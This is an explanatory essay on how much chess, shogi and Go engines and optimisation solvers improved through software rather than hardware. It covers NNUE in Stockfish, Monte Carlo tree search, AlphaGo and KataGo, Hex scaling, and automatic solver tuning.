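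The shogi network has 125,388 inputs per king and about 32 million weights in its first layer. Nasu chose the layer sizes so that the engine would examine as many positions per second as it did with the linear evaluation. The paper reports no experiments and refers readers to the results of that year's world computer shogi championship.

### The work for one ordinary move

The first chess version has 41,024 inputs per king. Of these, 40,960 are the combinations of 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece. The other 64 are unused and left over from shogi.

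Suppose White moves a knight from g1 to f3. In White's list, the engine subtracts the column for a knight on g1 and adds the column for a knight on f3. It does the same in Black's list, for a total of four columns of 256 numbers. A capture requires one more column in each list. The table compares this method with two slower ones.

| Method | First-layer operations | Multiplications in later layers | Total |
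|---|---|---|---|
| Process every input | 21 million | 17,440 | 21 million |
| Add only the columns for the pieces on the board (up to 30) | 15,360 | 17,440 | 32,800 |
| Update the previous sums | 1,024 | 17,440 | 18,464 |

Most of the saving comes from ignoring inputs that are 0, which reduces the work about 640-fold. The update cuts the first layer's arithmetic by a factor of 15, but reduces the total by only 44 percent because the later layers then account for almost all of it. The saving is smaller when a king moves, because the move changes every input in that king's list and the engine has to add up the whole list again.

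The table also shows why there can be so many inputs. Extra inputs use more memory but add little arithmetic as long as each move changes only a few of them.

### From shogi to Stockfish 12

Shogi programmers soon adopted NNUE in YaneuraOu and Kristallweizen, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *NNUE*. Both engines are adapted from Stockfish, so the network already worked with a search much like Stockfish's. A programmer known as Nodchip brought NNUE to chess in 2019, and the Stockfish team merged it on 6 August 2020.

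Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the same engine with and without the network. With one processor thread and 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, the network added 92.8 rating points over 60,000 games. With eight threads and twice as much time, it added 89.5 points over 40,000 games. The margin of error was about 2 points in both tests. Both sides had equal time, so these gains already account for the slower evaluation, which cp4space estimates halved the number of positions examined per second.

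Later that month, the team limited the network to positions with fairly even material and used the old evaluation for the rest. This added 20 points, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a copy of a Chess Programming Wiki article. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the total gain over version 11 at about 130 points, below the 174 or more in the team's later figures. Both totals include other changes since version 11, so the direct tests are better evidence of what the network contributed.

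### Larger networks and smaller gains

The table lists the main network changes since then. Each gain is measured against the previous release unless the table names another version, and it includes the effect of changes to the search.

| Version | Network | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 (2020) | first network | about 130 points |
| Stockfish 13 (2021) | retrained on billions of positions | at least 35 points |
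| Stockfish 14 (2021) | larger first layer, data from Leela | 4 game pairs won for each one lost |
| Stockfish 15.1 (2022) | fifth design | 2 game pairs won for each one lost |
| Stockfish 16 (2023) | sixth design | up to 50 points over version 15 |
| Stockfish 16.1 (2024) | eighth design, second small network for easy positions | up to 27 points |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | tenth design, inputs for threatened pieces | up to 46 points over version 17 |
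| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | sixteenth design, inputs for pairs of pawns, small network removed | up to 44 points |

The network in version 14 had 45,056 inputs per king and 520 numbers per column, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. That makes about 23 million weights in the first layer, up from 10.5 million in version 12. The networks have since become much larger. In February 2026, developers saved 13 MB by removing a single type of threat input (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026), while the entire first layer of the 2020 network took up about 21 MB.

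*Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (Next Chess Move, 2025) reports tests of the threat inputs that separate the effect of a new network from that of other changes. Judging by wins and losses, the new network gained about 2 points (±1.4) in short games, 4 (±2.0) in long games and 7 (±2.7) in very long ones. The new design seems to benefit from more thinking time, as it would from faster hardware. On ARM processors, the kind used in phones, the gain in long games was larger, at 13.9 points.

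Other open-source engines, including Monty, had tried threat inputs before Stockfish did. The idea did not come from a large computation, but adapting it to Stockfish took contributors more than half a year and a discussion of over 11,000 messages.

### Where the training positions came from

Developers train an evaluation network on positions paired with scores that the network should learn to reproduce. For the first chess networks, Stockfish produced the scores by searching each position several moves deep with its hand-written evaluation. The network learned to predict the result of that search without doing it. Developers could then put the network into Stockfish, produce better scores and repeat the process.

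cp4space estimates that producing the scores takes orders of magnitude more computing than training the network on them, because each score requires thousands of evaluations. Even so, the total was probably modest at first. The team described the early training sets as "millions of positions". If a set had 100 million positions and each score took 5,000 evaluations, a processor core evaluating a million positions per second would need about six days. Hirsch's small change to null-move pruning took 231 days of processor time to test.

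This estimate leaves out the years developers spent tuning the hand-written evaluation on Fishtest. The first networks learned from the results of searches that used this evaluation, so they inherited some of the knowledge gained from the Fishtest games.

From Stockfish 14 onward, a growing share of the training data came from Leela Chess Zero. Leela follows the approach of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. It plays its games on volunteers' GPUs, and each new network is trained on the results of searches that used the previous one. Leela's data provided billions of positions for Stockfish 14, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. By version 17, the Stockfish team called this data "essential" for training.

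The Stockfish 17 announcement also describes Leela as generally considered the strongest GPU engine. Stockfish 18 used more than 100 billion positions of Leela data. For Stockfish 19, the team used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network.

The announcements for versions 18 and 19 give no figure for the computing behind this data, so the following estimates are rough. If Leela evaluated 500 positions before each move it played, 100 billion moves would require 50 trillion evaluations, which would take one machine about 40 years at 40,000 per second. Rescoring 200 billion positions with one evaluation each would take only about 58 days at the same speed. Both estimates could be wrong by a large factor, because Leela's speed depends heavily on the GPU and the size of the network.

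Stockfish's developers did not have to pay for most of this because Leela's volunteers had already played the games to improve their own engine. Stockfish's developers train their networks on GPUs, although the finished engine does not use one.

### Would NNUE have worked on a computer from 2000?

NNUE runs on a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, a processor from about 2001, according to a test in Next Chess Move's *Provide vectorized NNUE code for SSE2 and MMX targets*. Stockfish examined 38,951 positions per second without vector code for that processor and 80,586 with new code that used MMX, a set of vector instructions Intel introduced in the 1990s. The programmer reported that NNUE slowed the engine, relative to the hand-written evaluation, about as much as it did on modern processors.

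Speed alone does not show that the network improved play. In the TalkChess discussion *Stockfish with new NNUE architecture and bigger net released* (2021), one participant wrote that someone had tested both evaluations on a Pentium III and found the hand-written one much weaker. The post doesn't say how many games were played, so this is weak evidence, but the result is plausible. At three minutes per move, 80,586 positions per second is more than 14 million positions per move. In the earlier tests of Stockfish 8 and 9 at slow speeds, doubling the search added only 14 to 45 points, so halving the speed would probably lose fewer points than the better evaluation gained. In very fast games on the same machine, the hand-written evaluation could be stronger.

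NNUE runs much faster with vector instructions, but it can work without them. chrisw (2026), in *CSTal2.07-Scalar builds for Legacy PCs now released*, compared two builds of another neural engine, Chess System Tal. On a laptop, the build that used AVX2, a modern set of vector instructions, examined about 1.5 million positions per second, and the one without vector instructions examined about 350,000. Both produced the same evaluations. The second build was slower by a factor of about 4.3, or roughly two doublings. If each doubling is worth 50 or 100 points, that slowdown could cancel much of a network's advantage.

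The newest networks may therefore not be best for old machines. In the 2021 discussion, another user found that a new default network did worse than an earlier one on a slow computer without AVX2. An engine developer in *HCE and NNUE and vectorisation* (2021) concluded that anyone who claims a network beats a hand-written evaluation should add "on AVX2 hardware".

Training a small network in 2000 also looks possible. At the Pentium III's measured speed, scoring the hypothetical set of 100 million positions would have taken about 72 days on one machine, or a few days on 20 machines. The scores would have been worse because the engines of 2000 were weaker. Training would have been slow without GPUs, but the network is small, and any one position involves only a few dozen columns of its first layer.

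So the main obstacle was probably not the speed of the computers that would have run the network. Thorsten Czub argued on TalkChess that neural networks came to chess as a side effect of Leela's use of GPUs, and that nobody had seriously considered them before. GPU programs clearly encouraged the change, since Nasu cites the success of large networks in Go as the reason shogi programmers were trying them. But the method owes more to shogi's linear evaluations, which already had huge numbers of learned weights, updated quickly and ran on ordinary processors. Programmers had used these evaluations widely since 2009, when the source code of the Bonanza engine became public.

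### Hardware gain or software gain

The network added about 93 points on the same machine with the same thinking time, so this counts as a software gain. But the network also depends on the computers that trained it, and part of the gain could be attributed to hardware if they are included.

There is a strong case for calling the first jump a software gain, even when training is included, because the main change was in the design. The early networks learned from searches on ordinary processors, which probably took little computing by Fishtest's standards.

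Later gains are harder to classify. The hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network when the team removed it in August 2023, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The gap had grown by more than 150 points since the merger. Better network designs and far more training data, much of it generated on GPUs, both contributed. The gap may also have grown partly because developers had stopped improving the old evaluation and were tuning the search to suit the network.

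Christiano's choice of Stockfish 8 avoided this problem but left out a design that would probably have helped on much older machines. A more informative experiment would train the 2020 and 2026 network designs on each year's data, then test all four networks on one machine with the same search. The new design's gain on the old data would show how much the new ideas helped without the extra training computation. The new design might gain much more on the new data, since larger networks usually need more examples, and that extra gain would depend on both the design and the data.

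## Computer Go before and after Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs using large neural networks beat the best human players before shogi and chess programs adopted the smaller networks known as NNUE. Go programs first needed a new kind of search, because after decades of work with alpha-beta search they still played at the level of weak amateurs.

### Why alpha-beta search failed in Go

Each extra half-move multiplies the work of alpha-beta search by about 16 in Go, compared with 6 in chess, even with the best possible move order. A Go game also lasts about 300 turns, according to the review article *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, so a search of a few half-moves covers very little of it.

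The number of moves is not the main obstacle to playing Go well by computer. On a 9-by-9 board, Go has about as many legal moves as chess and fewer possible positions. Yet in 2006, Coulom noted in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that programs using chess techniques still could not beat experienced players on that board.

Evaluating positions is the harder problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, Gelly and Silver (2011) call such counts "next to worthless" in Go, and the effect of a stone may appear only 50 or 100 moves later. A chess engine can also keep searching until it reaches a quiet position, with no captures pending, before it evaluates. In Go, the fate of several groups of stones often remains open even when nobody can capture anything.

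### Hand-built programs and the Ing challenge

Before 2006, most Go programs relied on thousands of patterns entered by hand, sometimes by experts over many years. The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest, used its patterns to suggest moves. It ran small alpha-beta searches to decide whether individual groups would live or die, then combined the results into an evaluation of the whole board.

As amateur Go players improve, their rank number falls to 1 kyu and then rises from 1 dan. A difference of one rank corresponds to one handicap stone, which the weaker player places on the board before the game. In the Ing challenge, which ran until 2000, each year's best program played young trainee professionals of about 6 dan and could win larger prizes at smaller handicaps. Grace reports that the smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but stayed the same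 for another three years. On average, it fell by slightly less than one stone a year.

A program that needs 13 stones against a 6 dan player is at about 8 kyu, if one stone equals one rank even at such large handicaps. The best hand-built programs later reached 5 or 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. Faster computers did not help these programs much, because the programs could not use extra thinking time effectively, according to Gelly and Silver.

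### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program called Gobble to find "the minimum of go knowledge" that reasonable play requires. Gobble, described in the paper *Monte Carlo Go*, plays many random games from the current position to the end, where counting the score is easy, and picks the move that does best on average. Gelly and Silver put Gobble at about 25 kyu. Coulom writes in a later history, *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, that it was "not taken seriously".

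Plain random sampling requires many games and assumes that the opponent replies at random. Estimating a move's win rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 random games, or playouts, so testing all 81 opening moves on a 9×9 board takes about 810,000. More playouts cannot correct for the assumption of random replies. A move with one obvious refutation still looks good if that refutation rarely occurs in random play.

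Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) addresses both by building a game tree from the results. Each playout has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, choosing at each position according to past results.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. **Playout.** It plays random or partly random moves from there to the end of the game.
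4. **Update.** It adds the result to the win and visit counts of every position it passed through in the tree.

If the opponent has a strong reply, later playouts choose it more often, and the average result of the original move falls. Selection has to balance moves that have done well against moves with few trials. A common rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the move with the highest value of

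W/N + c × √(ln t / N)

where W is the number of wins for the player to move, N is the number of playouts through that move, t is the total for all moves and c is a constant. The table applies it to three moves with win counts from Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, with c set to 1.

| Move | Wins | Win rate | Bonus for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 15 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
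| B | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| C | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.09 |

The program tries C, although A has won far more often. If C loses, its total falls to 0.99 and the program tries A next. If C wins, its total rises to 1.13 and the program tries it again. Over many playouts, the program tries the best moves most often but never rules out any move permanently.

### Crazy Stone, UCT and MoGo

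Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, introduced tree search of this kind to Go in 2006. It used a different selection formula, based on the probability that a move is better than the current best. Coulom also found that the average of the playouts understates a position's value and the value of the best move overstates it, so Crazy Stone combined the two. With 128 playouts on a 9-by-9 board, the average was 3 points too low and the best move's value was 37 points too high.

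On an AMD Athlon 3400+ processor, Crazy Stone won 25 percent of its 9-by-9 games against GNU Go, a hand-built program, when it had four minutes per game, and 36 percent when it had sixteen. GNU Go used only about 22 seconds per game. Crazy Stone lost mostly to tactics that were too deep for its search, and won by evaluating the whole board better.

In the same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, which applies the UCB rule at every position in the tree. They proved that the search eventually finds the best move, although this may take an extremely long time. MoGo was the first Go program to use UCT. Its developers found two improvements that helped more than a large increase in computing did, as the table shows. MoGo played all the games on a 9-by-9 board against GNU Go, and the last column converts the change in win rate into rating points.

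| Change to MoGo | Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds per move instead of 5 | 26% | 51.5% | 192 |
| Local patterns in playouts, at 70,000 playouts per move | 41% | 80% | 303 |
| RAVE, at 3,000 playouts per move | 24% | up to 60% | 271 |

The first two rows come from *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, by Wang and Gelly. Their patterns cover only 3×3 areas of the board and mostly suggest replies next to the last move, so the playouts contain plausible local sequences. Twelve times as much thinking time added 192 points, or 54 per doubling. At that rate, the patterns improved play as much as a 50-fold increase in computing would, though this comparison ignores any extra time the patterns take.

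The third row, from Gelly and Silver, shows the effect of rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which judges a move by every playout in which the player made that move at any later point. This estimate is quick but biased. Gobble had used the same shortcut in 1993. With RAVE, MoGo played best without the UCB bonus, so the part of UCT that the convergence proof relies on was not essential to MoGo's strength.

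By 2007, the MCTS programs MoGo and Crazy Stone were rated about 700 points above GNU Go on the 9-by-9 Computer Go Server. On the full board, Zen, another MCTS program, had reached 4 dan on KGS by 2011, nine ranks above the hand-built programs' 6 kyu.

### Could it have worked in 1993?

Bouzy and Helmstetter, who revived Brügmann's idea of evaluating positions by random games, wrote in *Monte-Carlo Go Developments* that increasing computer power had helped make the method usable in Go.

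A rough estimate from MoGo's results suggests that a 1993 desktop computer could probably have outplayed the hand-built programs of 2006 on a small board. With purely random playouts, MoGo did equally well at 20 seconds per move and at 70,000 playouts per move, which suggests about 3,500 playouts per second. With RAVE and some built-in knowledge, it beat GNU Go in 69 percent of games using 3,000 playouts per move. If a 1993 desktop was 100 times slower, which is close to a doubling of speed every two years, those 3,000 playouts would have taken it 86 seconds, or about 43 minutes for the 30 moves it would make in a game. RAVE and the built-in knowledge would slow this down somewhat.

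The full board would have been much harder because it has about 4.5 times as many points, which makes both games and playouts longer. The same 3,000 playouts per move would have taken about 14 hours per game. On the small board, Crazy Stone, which lacked MoGo's refinements, would have needed almost seven hours to repeat one of its four-minute games.

Finding the refinements would also have been slow. Gelly and Silver played 2,300 games for each setting of RAVE that they tested. At the estimated speed, computing MoGo's moves in 2,300 games took about 16 hours on one processor and would have taken 68 days in 1993. A university with twenty idle workstations could still have done it in under four days. Gobble also did not search a tree, though the hardware would have allowed Brügmann or anyone else to add one. The 13-year delay on the small board was therefore due at least as much to a missing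 idea and a lack of interest as to slow machines, but strong play on the full board did have to wait for faster hardware.

### How much faster hardware helped

MCTS changed how Go programs benefit from faster hardware. Gelly and Silver report that MoGo gained about 100 rating points from each doubling of playouts on a 13-by-13 board, and perhaps more on the full board. That figure comes from games between versions of MoGo, and such games tend to exaggerate gains. Against the mixed opponents of the Computer Go Server, going from 3,000 to 10,000 playouts per move raised MoGo's rating from 1960 to 2110, or about 86 points per doubling.

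Grace describes tests of MoGo and of another program, Pachi, in which each further doubling added fewer points than the last. One of the tests also measures a software gain directly, because FatMan, a much weaker program, needed 16 times as many playouts per move as MoGo to play about as well (1,024 compared with 64).

Grace estimated from such data that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with hardware responsible for around half of the improvement. This estimate is plausible for the later years. If a stone equals about 100 points, doubling speed adds the same amount, and speed doubles every two years, then hardware adds half a stone a year. Zen gained close to one rank a year on KGS from 2009 to 2013, though programs there could run on any hardware.

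The estimate is less convincing for the years before 2006, because the scaling tests all used MCTS programs. Hand-built programs gained little from extra time, so hardware's direct share of their progress was probably well under half. The switch to MCTS then let Go programs benefit from computer speed that had previously helped them little. Some of the nine ranks gained by 2011 therefore came from adapting the software to faster hardware, since the same switch would have gained much less on the full board with a 1993 computer.

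### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5–0, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4–1. AlphaGo combined MCTS with neural networks. A policy network suggests promising moves, and a value network predicts who will win. In later programs of this kind, the value network replaces random playouts altogether, and the selection formula becomes

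V + c × P × √(total playouts) / (1 + N)

where V is the average predicted result of the move and P is the policy network's probability for it. After 100 playouts at a position, with c = 1.1, an untried move with P = 0.4 gets a bonus of 4.4, while one with P = 0.01 gets 0.11. The search can therefore ignore most of the legal moves most of the time.

AlphaGo used a large amount of hardware even to play. The exact amount is unknown, but Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

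AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games or strategic knowledge, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Both programs start with random play and follow the same cycle of self-play and training as Leela Chess Zero. The network learns to predict the moves that the search ranked highest and the winner of each game. The search plays better than the network alone, so training on its results improves the network, which in turn strengthens the next search.

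This cycle moved most of the computing into development. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took about 74 GPU-years to train. In Wu's tests, the trained ELF played on a single GPU at nine seconds per move. If it makes 120 moves in a game, its training used as much GPU time as two million games at that pace.

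### KataGo's 50-fold saving

Wu's program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, roughly one-fiftieth of the GPU time ELF used. In direct matches with both programs using 1,600 playouts per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games.

To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training, leaving out one technique each time. The table shows how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength without each technique.

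| Technique removed | Its purpose | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score prediction | shows the network which part of the board it misjudged | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | lets the network use information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | supply facts such as which stones are easy to capture | 1.55 |
| Playout cap randomisation | produces more finished games | 1.37 |
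| Prediction of the opponent's reply | gives the network more to learn from each position | 1.30 |
| Forced playouts with pruning | explores unusual moves without teaching the network to copy bad ones | 1.25 |

Some of these ideas are simple, such as playout cap randomisation, which shortens most searches so that more games can be played. Each game provides many positions for learning good moves but only one result for learning who wins. KataGo initially used a full search of up to 600 playouts on a quarter of turns and a fast search of 100 on the rest. The average is 225, so the same amount of computing produces almost 2.7 times as many games as it would with full searches on every turn. KataGo trained only on the positions with full searches.

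The six factors multiply to 9.1, but multiplying them assumes that the techniques do not overlap, as it did for integer programming. The two factors that depend on the rules of Go account for about 43 percent of the product on a logarithmic scale. Reaching 50 would require a further factor of 5.5. Wu attributes this remainder partly to differences in implementation and suspects that the short runs understate the effect of some techniques. KataGo also began with small, fast networks and enlarged them during training.

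Later versions of KataGo were stronger but gave up much of the saving in compute. By 2022, its newest networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the first run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is 41 GPU-years, more than half of ELF's total. The paper also introduced programs that could still beat KataGo by exploiting weaknesses that ratings from ordinary games do not reveal.

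Researchers still use KataGo as a model for training on limited hardware. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) describes it as the closest practical precedent for its own work, but cautions that KataGo's methods may not carry over directly, because the best way to divide computing between finishing games and searching positions depends on the game.

### Trading training for playing time in Hex

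Researchers can study this kind of training with much less computation on smaller games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and all the training took about 500 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours used to train ELF.

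Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points, or 150 per doubling. Widening the board by one cell multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Progress was smooth, without jumps that might suggest the network had found a key insight. Results on smaller boards predicted those on larger ones well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar relationships between compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

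Jones also measured the trade-off between training compute and playing compute. At equal strength, ten times as much training compute reduced the compute needed to play by a factor of about 15. The extra training uses nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the playing compute, so it reduces total compute once playing would otherwise use more than about ten times the original training compute.

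This trade-off makes software progress harder to measure. Someone who compared the two networks on one machine would record a 15-fold software gain, even though the only change was a longer training run. Some of the advantage that later KataGo networks have over the first probably also comes from longer training.

### Cheap ideas and large experiments

The switch to MCTS is the clearest example in Go of a large gain from insight that took little computation to find. To tune how Crazy Stone combined averages and best moves, Coulom ran about 800 million playouts, and repeated this a few times. At MoGo's estimated speed, each round would take less than three days on one processor. The 1,300 games that tested MoGo's patterns would have taken about nine days. Some of the insight still came from running these tests. Wang and Gelly found that the same patterns helped less when MoGo looked for them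 everywhere on the board, which would have been hard to predict without playing the games. Gelly, Wang and colleagues report in *MoGo* that the program's win rate against GNU Go rose from 65 to 81 percent between August and November 2006 at a fixed number of playouts, so small tests were enough for quick progress.

AlphaZero's method is also simple to describe, but it took a very large experiment to show that it could reach superhuman strength on the full board from random play. KataGo later did this with far less computing, so the scale of the first runs was not strictly necessary. However, Wu already knew that the method worked and could measure KataGo against published programs.

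KataGo's own improvements fall between these cases. Several adapt earlier ideas, such as predicting the opponent's reply, which Facebook researchers had tried in 2016. But if each two-day test used as many GPUs as the main run, it took 54 GPU-days, and the ten tests Wu reports together took slightly more computing than the main run. Global pooling, forced playouts and reply prediction had little effect early in training and helped more later, so a developer who could run only the first few hours of each test might have discarded all three.

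## Automatic tuning and machine-written solver code

The developers of KataGo and Stockfish think of most changes themselves and use computers to test them. Other systems also generate the changes, either by choosing a program's settings or, more recently, by writing its code.

### Searching through a solver's settings

Users can change many of a solver's settings, such as how often it restarts or how many cuts it adds. CPLEX 12.1 has 76 settings that affect its speed without changing the problem, and allowing only a few values for each gives 1.9 × 10^47 combinations. Algorithm configuration is an automated search through such combinations. The user supplies the solver, the allowed values, a set of sample problems and a score, usually the average running time with a penalty for timeouts. The tuning program runs the solver with one combination on some of the sample problems, calculates the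 score and uses it to choose the next combination.

ParamILS, which dates from 2007, automates what a patient person would do by hand. Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2014), in *ParamILS*, describe these steps:

1. Test the default settings and ten random combinations, and start from the best.
2. Change one setting at a time, keeping any change that improves the score, until no single change helps.
3. Make three random changes to escape from that point, then repeat step 2.
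4. Keep the result if it is at least as good as the previous one, and return to step 3. Occasionally, restart from a random combination.

Most combinations of settings are bad, so the method has to reject them quickly. Suppose the best combination so far solves 100 sample problems in a total of 10 seconds. If a new one is still working on the first problem after 10 seconds, it cannot have a lower total, so ParamILS stops it. In one test on a local search SAT solver, this rule let a simple version of ParamILS complete 12 rounds of search instead of 3 in the same time. A stricter rule, which compares every new combination with the best from any round, allowed 219 rounds.

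*Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2011) introduced SMAC, which, unlike ParamILS, predicts how untested combinations of settings will perform. SMAC fits ten decision trees to the results of all earlier runs. Each tree predicts running time from the settings and features of the problem, such as its size, and disagreement between the trees indicates uncertainty. SMAC then looks for combinations with a high expected improvement, which is the average amount by which they might beat the best one so far. Expected improvement can be high because the predicted time is short or because the prediction is very uncertain. SMAC alternates these candidates with random ones.

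SMAC tests a new candidate on one problem, then two more, then four more, always using problems on which it has already run the best combination so far. It rejects the candidate as soon as the candidate's average is worse than that combination's. But the 2011 version did not stop individual runs early. In one trial with a limit of 10,000 seconds per run, it performed only 49 runs in two days, and 15 of them reached the limit.

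In five hours of tuning with the same allowed parameter values, the tuning program SMAC reduced CPLEX's average time on a set of knapsack problems from 4.87 seconds to 1.24, and another tuning program, ParamILS, reduced it to 2.71. Choosing candidate settings at random and testing them the same way SMAC does reduced it to 3.11. On a set of auction problems, ParamILS did slightly better than SMAC.

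### Gains on one family of problems

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers*, used ParamILS to tune three MIP solvers separately for each of several families of similar problems. Each tuning took 20 days of processor time, in ten runs of two days each. They then took the settings that did best on the training problems and tested them on a separate set. The table shows how many times faster each solver ran on the test problems with the tuned settings than with its defaults.

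| Family | CPLEX | Gurobi | lpsolve (open source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | 2.0 | – | – |
| Knapsack | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Auctions, small | 2.1 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Auctions, large | 5.2 | 1.4 | 153 |
| Production lot sizes | 3.9 | 1.3 | 27 |
| Shift scheduling | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Wildlife corridors | 52 | 2.3 | 35 |

CPLEX's 52-fold speedup on wildlife corridors about matches the software gain that Koch and colleagues measured for MIP solvers between 2001 and 2020, but it applies to one family of problems and took no new code. CPLEX's own tuning tool, which tries a short list of settings chosen by its developers, ran for two days on the same family and returned the default settings. lpsolve gained nothing on two families because it solved no training problems within the 300-second limit, so ParamILS had no good result to build on.

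Whether tuning is worthwhile depends on how often someone will use the tuned solver. On wildlife corridor problems, the tuned version of CPLEX saves about 835 seconds per problem, so it must solve about 2,100 of them to save as much time as 20 days of tuning took. On the small auction problems it saves only 0.39 seconds each, which raises that number to more than 4 million.

Tuning a solver for many kinds of problems at once speeds it up much less than tuning it for one kind. The developer of Spear, a SAT solver, had spent a week tuning it by hand for software verification. According to the ParamILS paper, automatic tuning on a general collection of industrial formulas then made it 20 times faster on software verification and 1.3 times faster on hardware verification. Tuning it separately for each family instead made it more than 500 times faster on software verification and 4.5 times faster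 on hardware verification.

A solver's default settings may already suit some families of problems. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2013 contest whose organisers tuned 11 SAT solvers for each of nine families, using 2,250 days of processor time. On one family of circuit formulas, tuning cut the solver Lingeling's timeouts from 39 to 20 out of 302. Two other families consisted of hardware verification problems similar to those Lingeling's developer had used to set its defaults. Timeouts fell only from 28 to 26 on one of these and stayed at 69 on the other. Even so, Lingeling rose from fourth place among industrial solvers with default settings to first after tuning. A solver's rank can therefore depend partly on how well its defaults suit the test problems.

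### Overfitting to the training problems

A tuning program can also find settings that suit the training problems but not the rest of their family. The shift-scheduling family in the 2010 study had only 50 training problems, which differed a lot from one another. As tuning continued, CPLEX got faster on the training problems but sometimes slower on the test problems. In the table, tuning made CPLEX 2.5 times faster on this family, but when Hutter and colleagues repeated the tuning with the same budget, the speedup was only 1.1. A much shorter tuning run made CPLEX 20 percent slower than it was with its default settings. They suggest that about 1,000 training problems are usually enough to avoid this, but that running so many takes longer.

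Settings can also overfit to a time limit. In the ParamILS paper, CPLEX settings tuned on quadratic programs with a 300-second limit did well on new problems with the same limit, but lost their advantage when the limit was an hour. MapleSAT's switch of rules after 2,500 seconds is similar, except that a person chose it.

### Choosing a solver for each formula

A mixed benchmark contains many families of problems, so using several solvers is one way to do well on it. Suppose solver A takes 10 seconds on one formula and 1,000 on another, and solver B does the reverse. Each averages 505 seconds, but choosing the faster solver for each formula would reduce the average to 10.

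SATzilla makes this choice automatically. It learns from earlier runs to predict each solver's performance from features of a formula, then runs the solver with the best predicted performance (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011, *SATzilla*). It won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition. SATzilla cannot beat the virtual best solver of its group, so its success depends on people having written solvers with different strengths. *Hydra-MIP* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues) removes part of this dependence by automatically tuning one MIP solver in several ways and choosing among the versions.

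### Tuning Stockfish two games at a time

Chess engines need another method because one game gives very little evidence of whether a setting is better. Fishtest tunes Stockfish with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which changes all the chosen settings at once. The programmer Joona Kiiski introduced SPSA to the project in 2011.

Suppose the engine gives a bonus of 50 for having two bishops and 20 for a rook on an open file. SPSA flips a coin for each setting and moves it up or down by, say, 4. If the coins give up and down, one copy of Stockfish plays with bonuses of 54 and 16, and the other with 46 and 24. They play two games. The result r is the first copy's wins minus its losses, from −2 to 2, and each setting then changes by

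R × c × r × d

where c is the size of the trial change (4 here), d is +1 or −1 according to the coin, and R is a small constant. If the first copy wins, both settings move slightly towards its values. Any one result may reward a bad change that happened to accompany a good one, but the coins are independent, so such errors tend to cancel over many games. The advantage is that each step takes two games whether there are two settings or a hundred.

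The steps have to be tiny because the results are noisy. For evaluation settings, Kiiski's original program, *SPSA Tuner for Stockfish Chess Engine*, recommends R = 0.002 and c = 4 hundredths of a pawn at the end of a run. With those values, even a 2–0 result moves a setting by less than 0.02 hundredths of a pawn.

Tuning takes many games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20231210-2223* (2023) records tuning search settings with 44,000 games at 120 seconds plus 1.2 seconds per move. If these games take twice as long as Fishtest's ordinary long games, the tuning needed about 183 days of processor time, not counting any games played to confirm the result.

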